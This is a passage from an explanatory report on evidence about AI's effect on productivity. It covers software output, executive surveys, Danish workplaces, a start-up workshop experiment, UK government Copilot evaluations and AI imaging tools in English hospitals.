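Press accounts give different figures for releases. MIT Sloan reports 30%, the total for all three kinds of tool, while Quartz (2026) reports 20%, the figure for interactive agents alone. The 180% rise in coding activity also covers all three kinds, so it is comparable with the 30% but not the 20%.

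The totals add up separate estimates, with autocomplete measured in 2022 and the agents in 2025, so they do not describe any one group of developers. The percentages are also averages across people, and a developer who goes from one saved change a week to two counts as a 100% increase. Among the most active quarter of developers, interactive agents raised saved changes by 62%.

The release figures are the least certain. Most developers had published no releases before they started using a tool, so the researchers had to leave them out of this comparison. Releases rose by 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code but hardly at all among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's interactive agents, though with wide margins of error. The effect on releases also grew gradually over the 30 weeks, so part of the gap may exist because some of the extra code had not yet been released.

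More releases do not necessarily mean that people use more software. About 100,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store in April 2026, at least twice the monthly number in 2023 and 2024. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for them, but the data do not show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store.

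### How one slow step limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links in the chain of production. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as checking and testing, and a shortage of either limits what that stage can produce.

How much the scarcer input limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is zero, it cannot do so at all, as in the letter office, where the supervisor can check only sixty letters a day however many the clerks draft. The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which is close to zero.

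Suppose AI multiplies the work that reaches a stage by A, while human effort at that stage stays the same. If θ is the weight of the incoming work and 1 − θ the weight of the human effort, then:

output is multiplied by [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. For a 180% increase in AI-assisted work, A is 2.8. If the two inputs have equal weights:

[0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ [0.023 + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

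When AI-assisted work (A) rises by 180%, output rises by about 24%. If A keeps growing, its term in the formula, 0.023, shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. More AI-assisted work alone therefore can't raise output by more than about 26%, and the 180% increase already achieves nearly all of that gain. If human effort rises by a quarter as well, output rises by about 53%. At this stage an office would gain much more from extra checking than from faster drafting.

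The equal weights are only an illustration, and it is a coincidence that 24% is close to the 30% measured for releases. The researchers' own model has five steps between lines of code and releases, each with a weight of 0.75 on the incoming work. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228%, and applying the formula five times to that increase gives the following:

| Stage | Increase in the model | Increase measured |
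|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Saved changes | 30% | 36% |
| Proposed changes | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The researchers chose the weight and the elasticity to fit these same results, so the close match does not prove the model right. They call the model highly stylised. The model is more informative when applied to the other tools. With the chosen values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%, but interactive agents raised them by about 20%. The model can account for this only if the agents also help with later stages, such as preparing a change for checking. The limit on releases would then rise as AI takes on more of the stages.

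### A firm that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured as accepted code changes per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

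This result is compatible with the small rise in releases on GitHub. Demirer et al. also found that proposed changes, which come in the middle of the chain, more than doubled. He et al. did not count releases.

AI may not account for the whole increase. Developers who used AI produced about 1.46 times as many changes as they otherwise would have, based on a comparison with colleagues in the same month whose AI use had not changed. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, so the researchers could not tell whether AI caused it. Developers proposed only about 12% more changes when they first began to use AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. Productive developers also use AI more, which may explain part of that pattern.

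AI raised the number of code changes by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a figure the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This fits the infrastructure view that old systems limit the gains from AI, although the newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools.

Staff can meet a numerical target without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into two. That does not seem to have happened here, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

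The number of proposed code changes at the company tripled, while the number of people checking them rose by half. By the end, people reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes, up from about 19%.

In the letter office, this would mean no longer requiring the supervisor to read every letter. The weak-link arithmetic treats human effort as fixed and still necessary, but an organisation can change what people must check. The company's experience therefore supports the view that AI raises output when managers reorganise the work. Whether the new rules were wise depends on how many mistakes the old checks caught.

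The reversal rate is a poor measure of code quality. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices a serious fault and undoing the change is easier than fixing the fault. The rate leaves out faults that nobody has found, faults that developers fix with another change, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Some faults may also take longer to find because fewer people are reading the code.

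Bug fixes rose faster than other kinds of change, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. But developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is evidence against a sudden fall in code quality.

Checking has become thinner at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that human reviewers left fewer comments per line on all kinds of proposed changes, whether or not AI had written them.

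A count of changes also leaves out their cost and value. Spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per proposed change rose more than tenfold. A change counts the same whether or not anyone wanted it. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment.

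### What executives report for whole firms

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 89% said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said that it had not affected employment. Some of the firms did not use AI. But even if every executive at those firms reported no effect on productivity, about 84% of executives at firms with AI must also have reported none.

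The survey defined productivity as sales per employee, so time saved raises productivity only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. An executive can therefore truthfully report no effect even if staff finish their work early.

Small gains are also hard to see. The 1.3 hours a week that Copilot saved on email are about 3% of a 40-hour week. If a quarter of a firm's staff had the tool and turned all of that time into extra sales, sales per employee would rise by about 0.8%. Few executives could distinguish that rise from the other changes in sales over three years. Executives who report no effect may therefore often mean that they can't see one, which is compatible with real savings for individual workers.

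A survey of American finance executives at about the same time seems to contradict this. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 750 executives put AI's effect on output per worker at an average gain of 1.8% in 2025 alone, compared with an average of 0.29% over three years for the four countries.

In both surveys, the median gain was zero, and a minority of firms accounts for the positive average. The average effect across a group of firms can therefore be positive even when nine in ten of them saw no effect.

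The wording of the questions explains much of the remaining difference. When asked about output per worker, an executive may count faster decisions or better work that has not yet brought in money. Baslandze and colleagues therefore also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. The result is much closer to sales per employee, and the average falls to 0.6%.

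| | Four-country survey | US survey, direct answer | US survey, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Sales per employee | Output per worker | Revenue growth minus employment growth |
| Period | Previous three years | 2025 | 2025 |
| Average effect of AI | 0.29% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Median effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 0.29% and 0.6% is harder to explain, especially because the lower figure covers a longer period. Part of it may come from how survey answers were converted into numbers. Yotzov and colleagues counted any gain below 5% as 2.5%, while Baslandze and colleagues counted a gain of 1 to 5% as 3% and gave more weight to very large gains. Another possible reason is that an executive who would not claim AI had made the firm more productive might still credit it with a little extra revenue when asked about revenue separately.

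The mix of firms probably matters less, since the American average stayed at 0.6% when the researchers weighted the sample to match the economy by firm size and sector. Executives interested in AI may still have been more willing to answer. The published results do not show exactly how much each of these causes contributes, but Baslandze and colleagues consider the two surveys broadly consistent.

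The same American executives reported a gain of 1.8%, but their own answers about revenue and staff implied only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue comes later, as the productivity J-curve would predict. They note that the gain calculated from executives' forecasts for 2026 was also 1.8%, though those forecasts are evidence only of what executives expect.

They may instead be overestimating what AI does for them. Quartz describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. METR later found some evidence that newer tools do speed developers up, but the trial shows how wrong people can be about time saved. Asking the same survey questions about 2026 would help to separate the two explanations. If the calculated gain for that year were again near 0.6%, delay would be a less convincing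 explanation.

The firms that gained most seem to have used AI to sell more. Firms that invested in AI in 2025 had calculated gains about one percentage point higher than firms that did not. Among the firms that invested, gains were larger where executives rated developing better products or reaching customers as a very important reason to do so. Firms whose executives stressed cutting labour costs showed no clear gain in revenue per worker. These are associations, and a growing firm may both invest in AI and look for new customers.

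## What happens when employers supply tools, training or examples

Testing which shortage holds organisations back means relieving one, leaving the rest alone and seeing whether results change. Employers relieve shortages when they buy a chatbot, run a course or tell staff to use AI, but seldom in a way that allows a fair comparison. The fullest record of such efforts comes from Denmark, and the most informative experiment from a programme for start-ups.

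### Tools, training and encouragement in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, studied 11 occupations whose tasks suit chatbots, including office clerks, accountants, teachers and software developers. With the national statistics office, they invited 115,000 workers to a survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces completed it. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

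About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% allowed it and only 6% prohibited it. Of those that encouraged it, 61% supplied a company chatbot and 39% offered training. Use varied widely with what the employer did:

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
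| All three | 93% |

Trying a chatbot once counts as use here, but the share of staff who used one every day was 7% where employers did none of these things, 18% where they only encouraged staff, and 28% where they did all three.

Encouragement costs employers almost nothing, yet it was associated with more use of AI tools than a company chatbot or a training course was. Workers who received training or a company chatbot without encouragement also reported smaller benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some employers introduced training and chatbots to prevent misuse, not to raise output. Workers trained by their employers were especially likely to have new tasks in ethics and compliance.

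These figures do not prove that the employers' efforts caused the extra use. The manager of the letter office might buy a company licence and announce that AI is welcome because half the clerks already use chatbots. A survey taken afterwards would find both encouragement and high use, although the use came first. A manager who likes new technology may also hire people who like it, and a clerk who never uses a chatbot may not notice that the office encourages its staff to use one.

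Humlum and Vestergaard checked some of these possibilities. The pattern held when they compared firms of similar age, size and productivity, when they compared workers with similar tasks, and when they took the employer's policy from colleagues' answers instead of the worker's own. Firms' measurable traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. These results make it less likely that encouragement is just a sign of a large or productive firm, but they don't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a keen manager. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as descriptive. The same doubt applies to the large differences in use between firms in Dillon and colleagues' Copilot experiment.

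### New tasks, but the same pay and hours

About 17% of chatbot users whose employers took the initiative said they had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did not. Roughly a third of the new tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% also reported new work, mostly dealing with their students' use of AI.

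To see whether any of this affected pay, Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-users from the change among users:

effect = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (non-users' pay after − non-users' pay before)

In an invented example, non-users' pay rose from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner a month, while users' pay rose from 43,600 to 45,780. Both groups' pay grew by 5%, so the effect of using AI is zero in percentage terms. The 9% pay gap between users and non-users was there from the start, so it is not evidence that using AI raised pay.

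In Danish records, AI users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users whose employers did not, but the gap predated ChatGPT. The researchers ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged use also changed by no more than 2%. Pay did not detectably rise for daily users or for workers whose employers provided all three forms of support.

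The method assumes that, without chatbots, pay would have grown equally fast in both groups. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers adjusted for this. The method also misses any effect that reaches everyone equally. Any such effect was probably small, since 99.5% of non-users said AI had not changed their earnings.

A limit of 2% still leaves room for modest gains. The average saving on email in the Copilot experiment was about 3% of a working week. If employers passed on half of such a saving in higher pay, earnings would rise by about 1.6%, too little for the Danish study to distinguish from zero. Pay also showed no gain among workers who said they saved over an hour a day. That is harder to explain this way, because an hour is about an eighth of a working day. They may have overestimated the saving, or their employers may have kept nearly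 all of it.

The researchers could not test whether output rose, because the firms' financial records available to them ended in 2022. Of the users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their employers may have received more work for the same pay. The pay and hours records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into common use.

Official data did show that, by December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations somewhat more often than non-users, particularly into IT support. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people often change occupation for better pay, so most of that rise could have happened without a chatbot. Employers' encouragement made little difference to how often users moved.

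### An experiment with examples

Several British businesses with no plans to use AI had asked for examples from their own industry. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested whether examples helped 515 start-ups from around the world. The researchers, from the business schools INSEAD and Harvard, coined the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding valuable uses for AI.

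One explanation for why access to AI tools may not change an organisation is that people have to search for the best uses. A manager who gets a chatbot first considers immediate tasks, such as drafting emails. A larger gain may require changing several steps of a process at once, which someone working on only one step is unlikely to think of.

The start-ups took part in an online programme run by INSEAD. According to Buteau, in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, every firm received about $25,000 worth of computing credits and tools from companies including OpenAI and Google Cloud, three hours of technical training a week, and a chance to pitch to investors. The researchers randomly varied the content of a separate one-hour weekly workshop.

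The 260 firms in the control group learned standard lessons for founders, such as how to define their customers and test an idea cheaply. The 255 treated firms studied companies that had reorganised around AI. At Gamma, a single product manager could release new features continuously without an engineering team. FazeShift had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers, and Ryz Labs used AI to build several prototypes at once. Ranger had automated so much of its service that it could put off raising venture capital.

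The treated firms found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, or 2.7 more per firm, which implies averages of about 8.8 and 6.1. The additional uses were mainly in product development, strategy and business operations. Use of AI for research and writing was about the same in both groups.

Treated firms also completed 12% more tasks. The whole increase came from internal work such as building products and financial models, and the firms did not hold more conversations with customers or investors. Buteau reports that they were 11 percentage points, or 18%, more likely to gain paying customers, which implies rates of about 72% for treated firms and 61% for the control group. Their revenue was 1.9 times the control group's.

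*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a firm in the treatment group that set up a chain of AI steps to classify bids, check that they followed the rules and set prices. During the programme, the firm went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers without hiring technical staff.

Demand for outside capital fell by 39.5%, or about $220,000 per firm, while demand for labour did not change. Both are measures of intention. When the experiment began, Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered a plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, to measure how much investment firms expected to seek and which skills they expected to hire. The treated firms had also just studied a company that delayed raising money, so some may have planned to raise less because the workshop made that seem wise, whether or not AI had cut their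 costs.

### How certain the revenue figure is

The published summaries give the revenue figure without a margin of error, which can be very wide for start-up revenue. If the average firm in each group would have earned $4,000, the 255 treated firms would need about $918,000 more in total to earn 1.9 times as much. Two exceptional firms earning about $460,000 each could account for all of that, and random assignment would put both in the treated group about a quarter of the time.

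The researchers planned to cap the most extreme financial figures so that a single runaway success could not decide the result. They report that revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above. About 25 firms in each group lie above that point, so a gain at the 90th percentile itself cannot come from only one or two firms.

The registered plan also listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the firm was still operating six months after the programme. The index combined four yes-or-no questions on whether the firm had launched a product, had customers, had revenue and had raised investment. Launches rose by 4.7 points and paying customers by 11. But Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a reader's notes, written partly with AI help, on the full paper, reports that 46.6% of treated firms had any revenue,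 compared with 48.1% of the control group. The survival result was not yet available when the paper appeared in March 2026.

The number of uses has a different weakness because founders reported it themselves. Those who had spent weeks studying uses of AI may have become better at noticing and describing their own. Independent reviewers removed invalid and repeated entries, but they could not add uses that control firms had not mentioned.

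The plan listed 585 enrolled firms, 70 more than the study analysed. Buteau reports that only 1.6% dropped out, probably counting just the firms that had begun to submit reports. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, so neither appears to have lost many more firms than the other, although the firms that left could still have differed.

Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. The researchers calculated this by spreading the difference in revenue over the 2.7 additional uses (1.26 to the power of 2.7 is about 1.9), so it is not separate evidence. The estimate is valid only if the workshops raised revenue in no other way, but they could also have raised it by giving founders more ambition or better ideas about pricing.

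The examples probably led firms to use AI more widely and win more customers. They plausibly raised revenue too, but the multiplier of 1.9 is only a rough estimate.

### Why the gains were at the top

Much of the concentration of gains at the top follows from arithmetic. If more than half the firms in each group had no revenue, the median firm earned nothing whether or not it saw the examples, so a difference could appear only in the upper half. The largest dollar gains would be at the top even if revenue rose by the same percentage at every firm with sales, since doubling $1,000 adds only $1,000 while doubling $40,000 adds $40,000.

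The pattern also has an economic explanation. A start-up that can build its product faster earns more only if people want the product. If customers are waiting, faster production can turn into sales almost at once; otherwise, AI has sped up a step that was not holding the firm back. *Mapping AI into Production* interprets the pattern as a sign that AI raises the upper range of what firms can achieve and does less to improve marginal firms.

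The percentiles rank firms by how they finished, so a firm near the top may have started in the middle. Thinking Aides reports that the benefits of the examples were no greater for founders with technical backgrounds or for firms that had made more progress beforehand. The effect on winning customers was stronger among firms that started with none. The researchers infer that general business skill was not what firms lacked, because if it had been, skilled founders would have gained more.

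### From a start-up to a hospital or a ministry

The experiment comes close to the direct test of the know-how view, because both groups of managers had the same tools and technical training, but only one group was given examples. It also supports part of the reorganisation view, since the examples showed rearranged work as well as clever prompts. But it did not include firms that redesigned their work without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gain depended on combining AI with redesigned work.

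The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard goes further and presents the mapping problem as the ultimate obstacle, ahead of cost and skills. The experiment cannot establish that ranking, because the researchers removed those two possible constraints by giving every firm credits and training. Nobody knows what the examples would have achieved without that support.

Even with tools, training or examples, a hospital or a ministry would face many more obstacles than a start-up. A founder who learns how another firm collects its payments can change the process within days, but a hospital manager with an equally good idea may need approval from doctors, data protection staff and a budget committee, and then a connection to a patient records system that may be decades old. Similarly, McElheran and colleagues found that the early losses from AI were mainly at older American factories.

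The start-ups had also applied to a programme about AI and could measure success in sales. A ministry has no sales to measure, and it cannot abandon the cases that its new system handles badly. The experiment counted tasks and customers, but Thinking Aides points out that it did not count errors. One use in the paper was an AI agent that drafted clinical trial plans. A start-up may be able to correct a bad plan before anyone acts on it, but a hospital that follows one could harm a patient.

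Examples from similar organisations are cheap to provide and could help a hospital find more uses for AI. This first step is the most likely to carry over from the start-ups. Their doubled revenue is almost no evidence of whether a hospital could then put those uses into practice.

### Trials in established organisations

Most randomised trials in established organisations have tested access to a tool. Few have tested training or other support, and fewer still have published results on output. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial in which the online marketplace Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer service staff an AI assistant they could use in customer chats. Service became faster and customers gave higher ratings, but the rate of repeat contact changed little.

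Not all of the best performers benefited. Top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from a conversation, replied more slowly while resolving the problem, and had more customers return immediately. These staff handle several chats at once, so the tool may have led them to divide their attention differently. The researchers advise managers to show top performers these results so that they can adjust, support that an ordinary licence does not include.

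Stockholm School of Economics' *GenAI at work* describes a trial at the Swedish truck maker Scania that separated access to AI tools from training. The trial followed three groups of staff for about six months from late 2024: one with no access, one with ChatGPT, and one with ChatGPT and structured training. In the preliminary results, over 80% of participants used the tools regularly, and about half of the group without access found AI tools for themselves.

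Trials of AI tools are hard to run when workers in the comparison group also use AI. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other use it, a tool that makes users 10% more productive will produce a difference of only 3% between the groups, because their use differs by 30 points. To detect that difference, researchers would need about eleven times as many workers as they would if everyone in one group and no one in the other used AI. Comparing the two Scania groups that both had ChatGPT avoids part of this problem, because the only planned difference between them is the training.

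Larger tests of training are planned. *Moving Laggards* registers a trial with about 10,000 employees of a large European bank, divided evenly into four groups that receive training, emails suggesting uses for AI, both or neither. The trial can show whether training and emails work better together. However, it mainly measures how much, how persistently and how well staff use AI, and a bank could improve all three without serving more customers.

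In *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance*, Wu and Xu (2025) planned a trial with about 500 sales staff at a Chinese education company, all of whom could use the same AI database. About a third would also receive demonstrations and regular reminders. The researchers would test whether more of these employees' customers signed up for another course, an outcome that matters directly to the employer. To stop colleagues passing on the advice, they planned to assign whole teams of about twelve rather than individuals. Only about thirteen teams would get the extra support, so the trial could detect only a large effect.

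Meanwhile, employers are training staff on the basis of weaker evidence. Semafor's *Behind Microsoft’s efforts to push AI adoption* reports that the bank Citi requires 180,000 employees to complete a half-hour module on writing prompts, and that about 4,000 staff have volunteered to promote AI to their colleagues. Such training is associated with higher AI use, but, as in Denmark, this may be because the workplaces keenest on AI arrange more of it.

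There is even less evidence on subsidies. The start-up programme gave its $25,000 package to every firm, so its results cannot show what the money achieved. The Copilot and Scania trials provided free licences, but only to selected workers within a firm, and did not change the firm's records, rules or budget. To test whether a lack of money and infrastructure limits adoption, researchers would have to pay some organisations, chosen at random, to repair their data and connect their systems.

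Such a test needs many organisations. A common rule of thumb for the number required in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the outcome across organisations and d is the effect that researchers hope to detect. If yearly changes in output typically vary by 20 percentage points and the subsidy is worth 3, each group needs about 710 organisations. If it is worth 10, 64 are enough. No country has that many comparable ministries, but many have hundreds of local offices, clinics or small firms, and a government that plans to fund them in stages could choose at random which ones go first.

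The interventions with published results compare as follows.

| Intervention | Where | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement, company chatbot and training | Danish workplaces, not randomised | Share of workers who had used chatbots (41% to 93%); new tasks | Pay and hours, to within 2% |
| Examples of firms reorganised around AI | Start-ups, randomised | AI uses, tasks completed, paying customers, revenue, capital sought | Planned hiring; share of firms with any revenue |
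| Copilot licence | Large firms, randomised | Time spent on email | Time in meetings; number of documents completed |
| AI assistant in customer chats | Alibaba, randomised | Speed of service; customer ratings | Repeat contacts, which changed little overall |

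## What has slowed adoption in government and health services

Public bodies often lack money, skills and modern systems at the same time. Some of the most detailed evidence on how this affects adoption comes from the UK, where auditors and committees of MPs have tracked the government's plans for years. Three evaluations cover civil servants' use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and researchers have followed one AI programme in English hospitals from contracting to daily use.

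### What auditors and MPs found

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023. About 37% had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes, and 70% described a lack of skills as a barrier.

Eighteen months later, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Use of AI in government* (2025) that out-of-date technology, poor data and weak data sharing were putting AI adoption at risk. Of the 72 legacy systems the government considered most dangerous to leave alone, 21 still had no money for repairs. The committee estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy systems in 2024, according to Computer Weekly. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the technology department, DSIT, did not know how many such systems existed in total.

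O'Sullivan (2026), in *Why Government is failing to scale AI across its departments*, gives a budgetary reason why many government pilots never expand. Governments often reserve innovation money for new projects, so teams build pilots that cannot connect to the old systems, and nobody pays to replace those systems. O'Sullivan runs digital services at a public body and is offering her opinion, but the 21 unfunded systems fit her account. She also considers technology the easiest part to fix. Staff routines are harder to change because they were built around the old systems, and staff may resist.

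Nobody is clearly responsible for solving the problem. DSIT contains a new "digital centre of government", but departments run their own systems. UKAuthority's *MPs highlight barriers to government adoption of AI* reports that the committee doubted whether the centre had enough leverage to change the rest of the public sector, and wanted a senior digital officer on the board of every department and agency. If the letter office belonged to a ministry, the centre could publish a standard for its records, but the ministry would have to find the staff and money to meet it.

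### What had changed by late 2026

In June 2026, the NAO warned that outdated systems and poor data were still hampering efforts to improve financial management across government, according to Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management* (2026). The same month, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found that outdated and insecure systems were common across the public sector and that the government had no clear plan for achieving its digital vision. The committee also argued that optimistic government claims, such as a £45 billion annual saving from digitisation, confuse and demoralise civil servants and teach them that over-optimism brings rewards.

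UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government replied in October, promising an action plan by the end of the year for setting up a taskforce on legacy systems. Nineteen months after the Public Accounts Committee called for urgent funding, the government was still planning the team that would oversee the repairs. It also agreed to write a strategy for reducing its dependence on a few large technology suppliers.

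The government also admitted in its reply that it cannot publish what departments spend on digital projects each year, because its financial systems do not allow it. Without those figures, ministers and MPs cannot tell whether money is going to AI licences or to the underlying systems that AI tools depend on. This makes it hard to say how much departments are held back by a shortage of money and how much by spending it on the wrong things.

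### Three evaluations of Copilot

The government gave many civil servants an AI tool while its old systems were still in place. Three evaluations cover the results. They overlap because the two departments that ran their own studies also took part in the larger trial.

| | Government Digital Service | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
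| Who received them | Staff in 12 organisations | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and people whom colleagues nominated |
| Evidence on time | 7,115 users' estimates of their daily saving | 300 users' diaries of each task for a week | Survey of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours per drafted document to a loss of 0.6 hours per scheduling task | 19 minutes a day |
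| Measured output? | No | No | No |

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives the best-known figure for time saved, 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. The trial ran from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Users chose a range for the time they saved on an average day, and the evaluators averaged the midpoints. Only 36% of licence holders answered, and people who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply. If the licence holders who did not answer had saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes. That is probably too low, since around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month.

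*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) estimated time savings from staff records of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then subtracted the time staff spent on output they never used, or on tasks they did only because they had the tool. These corrections cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour.

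Even so, combining the corrected averages with the number of tasks of each type gives a saving of roughly 25 minutes per diary keeper per working day, almost the same as in the larger trial. This agreement is weaker evidence of real savings than it looks, because both evaluations rely on staff guessing how long a task would have taken without Copilot, and about two-thirds of the department's licence holders did not return a usable diary.

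The department also watched six users and five non-users carry out set tasks. Users summarised reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for non-users, and their summaries were better. They made presentation slides in 11 minutes instead of 19, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while non-users scored 5. Users were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, although the diaries had recorded a time saving. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, but they show why time alone is a poor measure, since a survey of time saved would count the inaccurate slides as a saving of eight minutes.

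The department found no robust evidence that Copilot improved productivity. However, measuring productivity was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it, so the result does not rule out an improvement. The evaluators asked only six colleagues without licences, who had noticed no improvement in the productivity of licence holders. Some users said they spent the time they saved on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

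The Department for Work and Pensions, or DWP (2026), added a comparison group of non-users and adjusted for grade, job and keenness on AI. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Keen volunteers may still have differed from their colleagues in other ways, and these savings were also self-reported. The figure is plausible, since the randomised Copilot experiment in large firms found a saving of about 16 minutes a day on email alone.

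DWP's main work is paying benefits and helping people find jobs, but the trial left out the front-line staff who do this work in Jobcentres. Helping a policy adviser draft emails faster may never affect how long a claimant waits. To find out whether Copilot changes the service, the department would have to give it to some randomly chosen offices and count the claims they settle and the mistakes they make.

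### From contract to use in English hospitals

The hospital programme went further, because it built AI into a clinical process. In July 2023 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, launched a £21 million fund to bring AI to chest X-rays and CT scans. The fund covered 66 of the 124 NHS trusts that run acute hospitals, or about £320,000 per trust. The trusts worked together in 12 regional imaging networks.

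Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and documents. They studied three in depth:

| | Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signed | November 2023 | March 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | September 2024 | July 2024 | January 2025 |
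| Months from contract to first use | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Months late at first use | – | 9 | 7 | 13 |

Across the programme, 24 trusts were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Eighteen months after the planned start, a third of the trusts had still not started using them.

Most of the delay in the three networks came before installation. Together, the networks were 29 months late in first using their tools, and late contracts account for 20 of those months. To choose a supplier, each network had to assemble a panel that understood AI, lung disease, hospital computer systems and public purchasing, during the busy winter period. Each network received between four and nine bids. Some panel members struggled with long technical documents and felt unable to tell the bids apart, and few bids explained how the tool would fit the hospitals' systems.

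Every network then had queries from losing suppliers, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their member trusts. Some appointed a lead trust to sign and others left each trust to complete its own contract, which added several weeks. The ten networks read about 66 bids from 16 suppliers and chose only two suppliers between them.

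Once the contracts were in place, the trusts had to connect the tools to the systems that store scans and manage radiologists' work. These systems differed, so staff often had to repeat the job at each trust. Each trust also had its own procedure for approving the tools' safety and use of data. Many could not or would not accept forms in another trust's format, and some approval committees seldom met. Before NHS England released the money, it required figures on how well the service worked without AI. Seven networks had trouble producing these quickly because the data were spread over several systems.

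Some trusts had a project manager to arrange meetings and chase approvals. Elsewhere, clinicians and other staff did this on top of their normal jobs.

This is close to the subsidy test identified as missing in the previous section, although NHS England did not choose the trusts at random. The fund largely removed price as an obstacle, and national approval had already confirmed that the tools met basic legal and security requirements. The remaining obstacles were mostly shortages of staff time, shared systems, knowledge of AI and authority to decide for more than one trust. The study cannot show how many months of delay each shortage caused.

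### What the most successful network had

One network avoided much of the repeated work because its trusts had moved to the same computer systems before the programme began. Staff could set up the AI once for the whole network and introduce common codes that moved urgent scans up every hospital's list. A second network tried to standardise its systems during the programme, which delayed the AI but may help with future tools.

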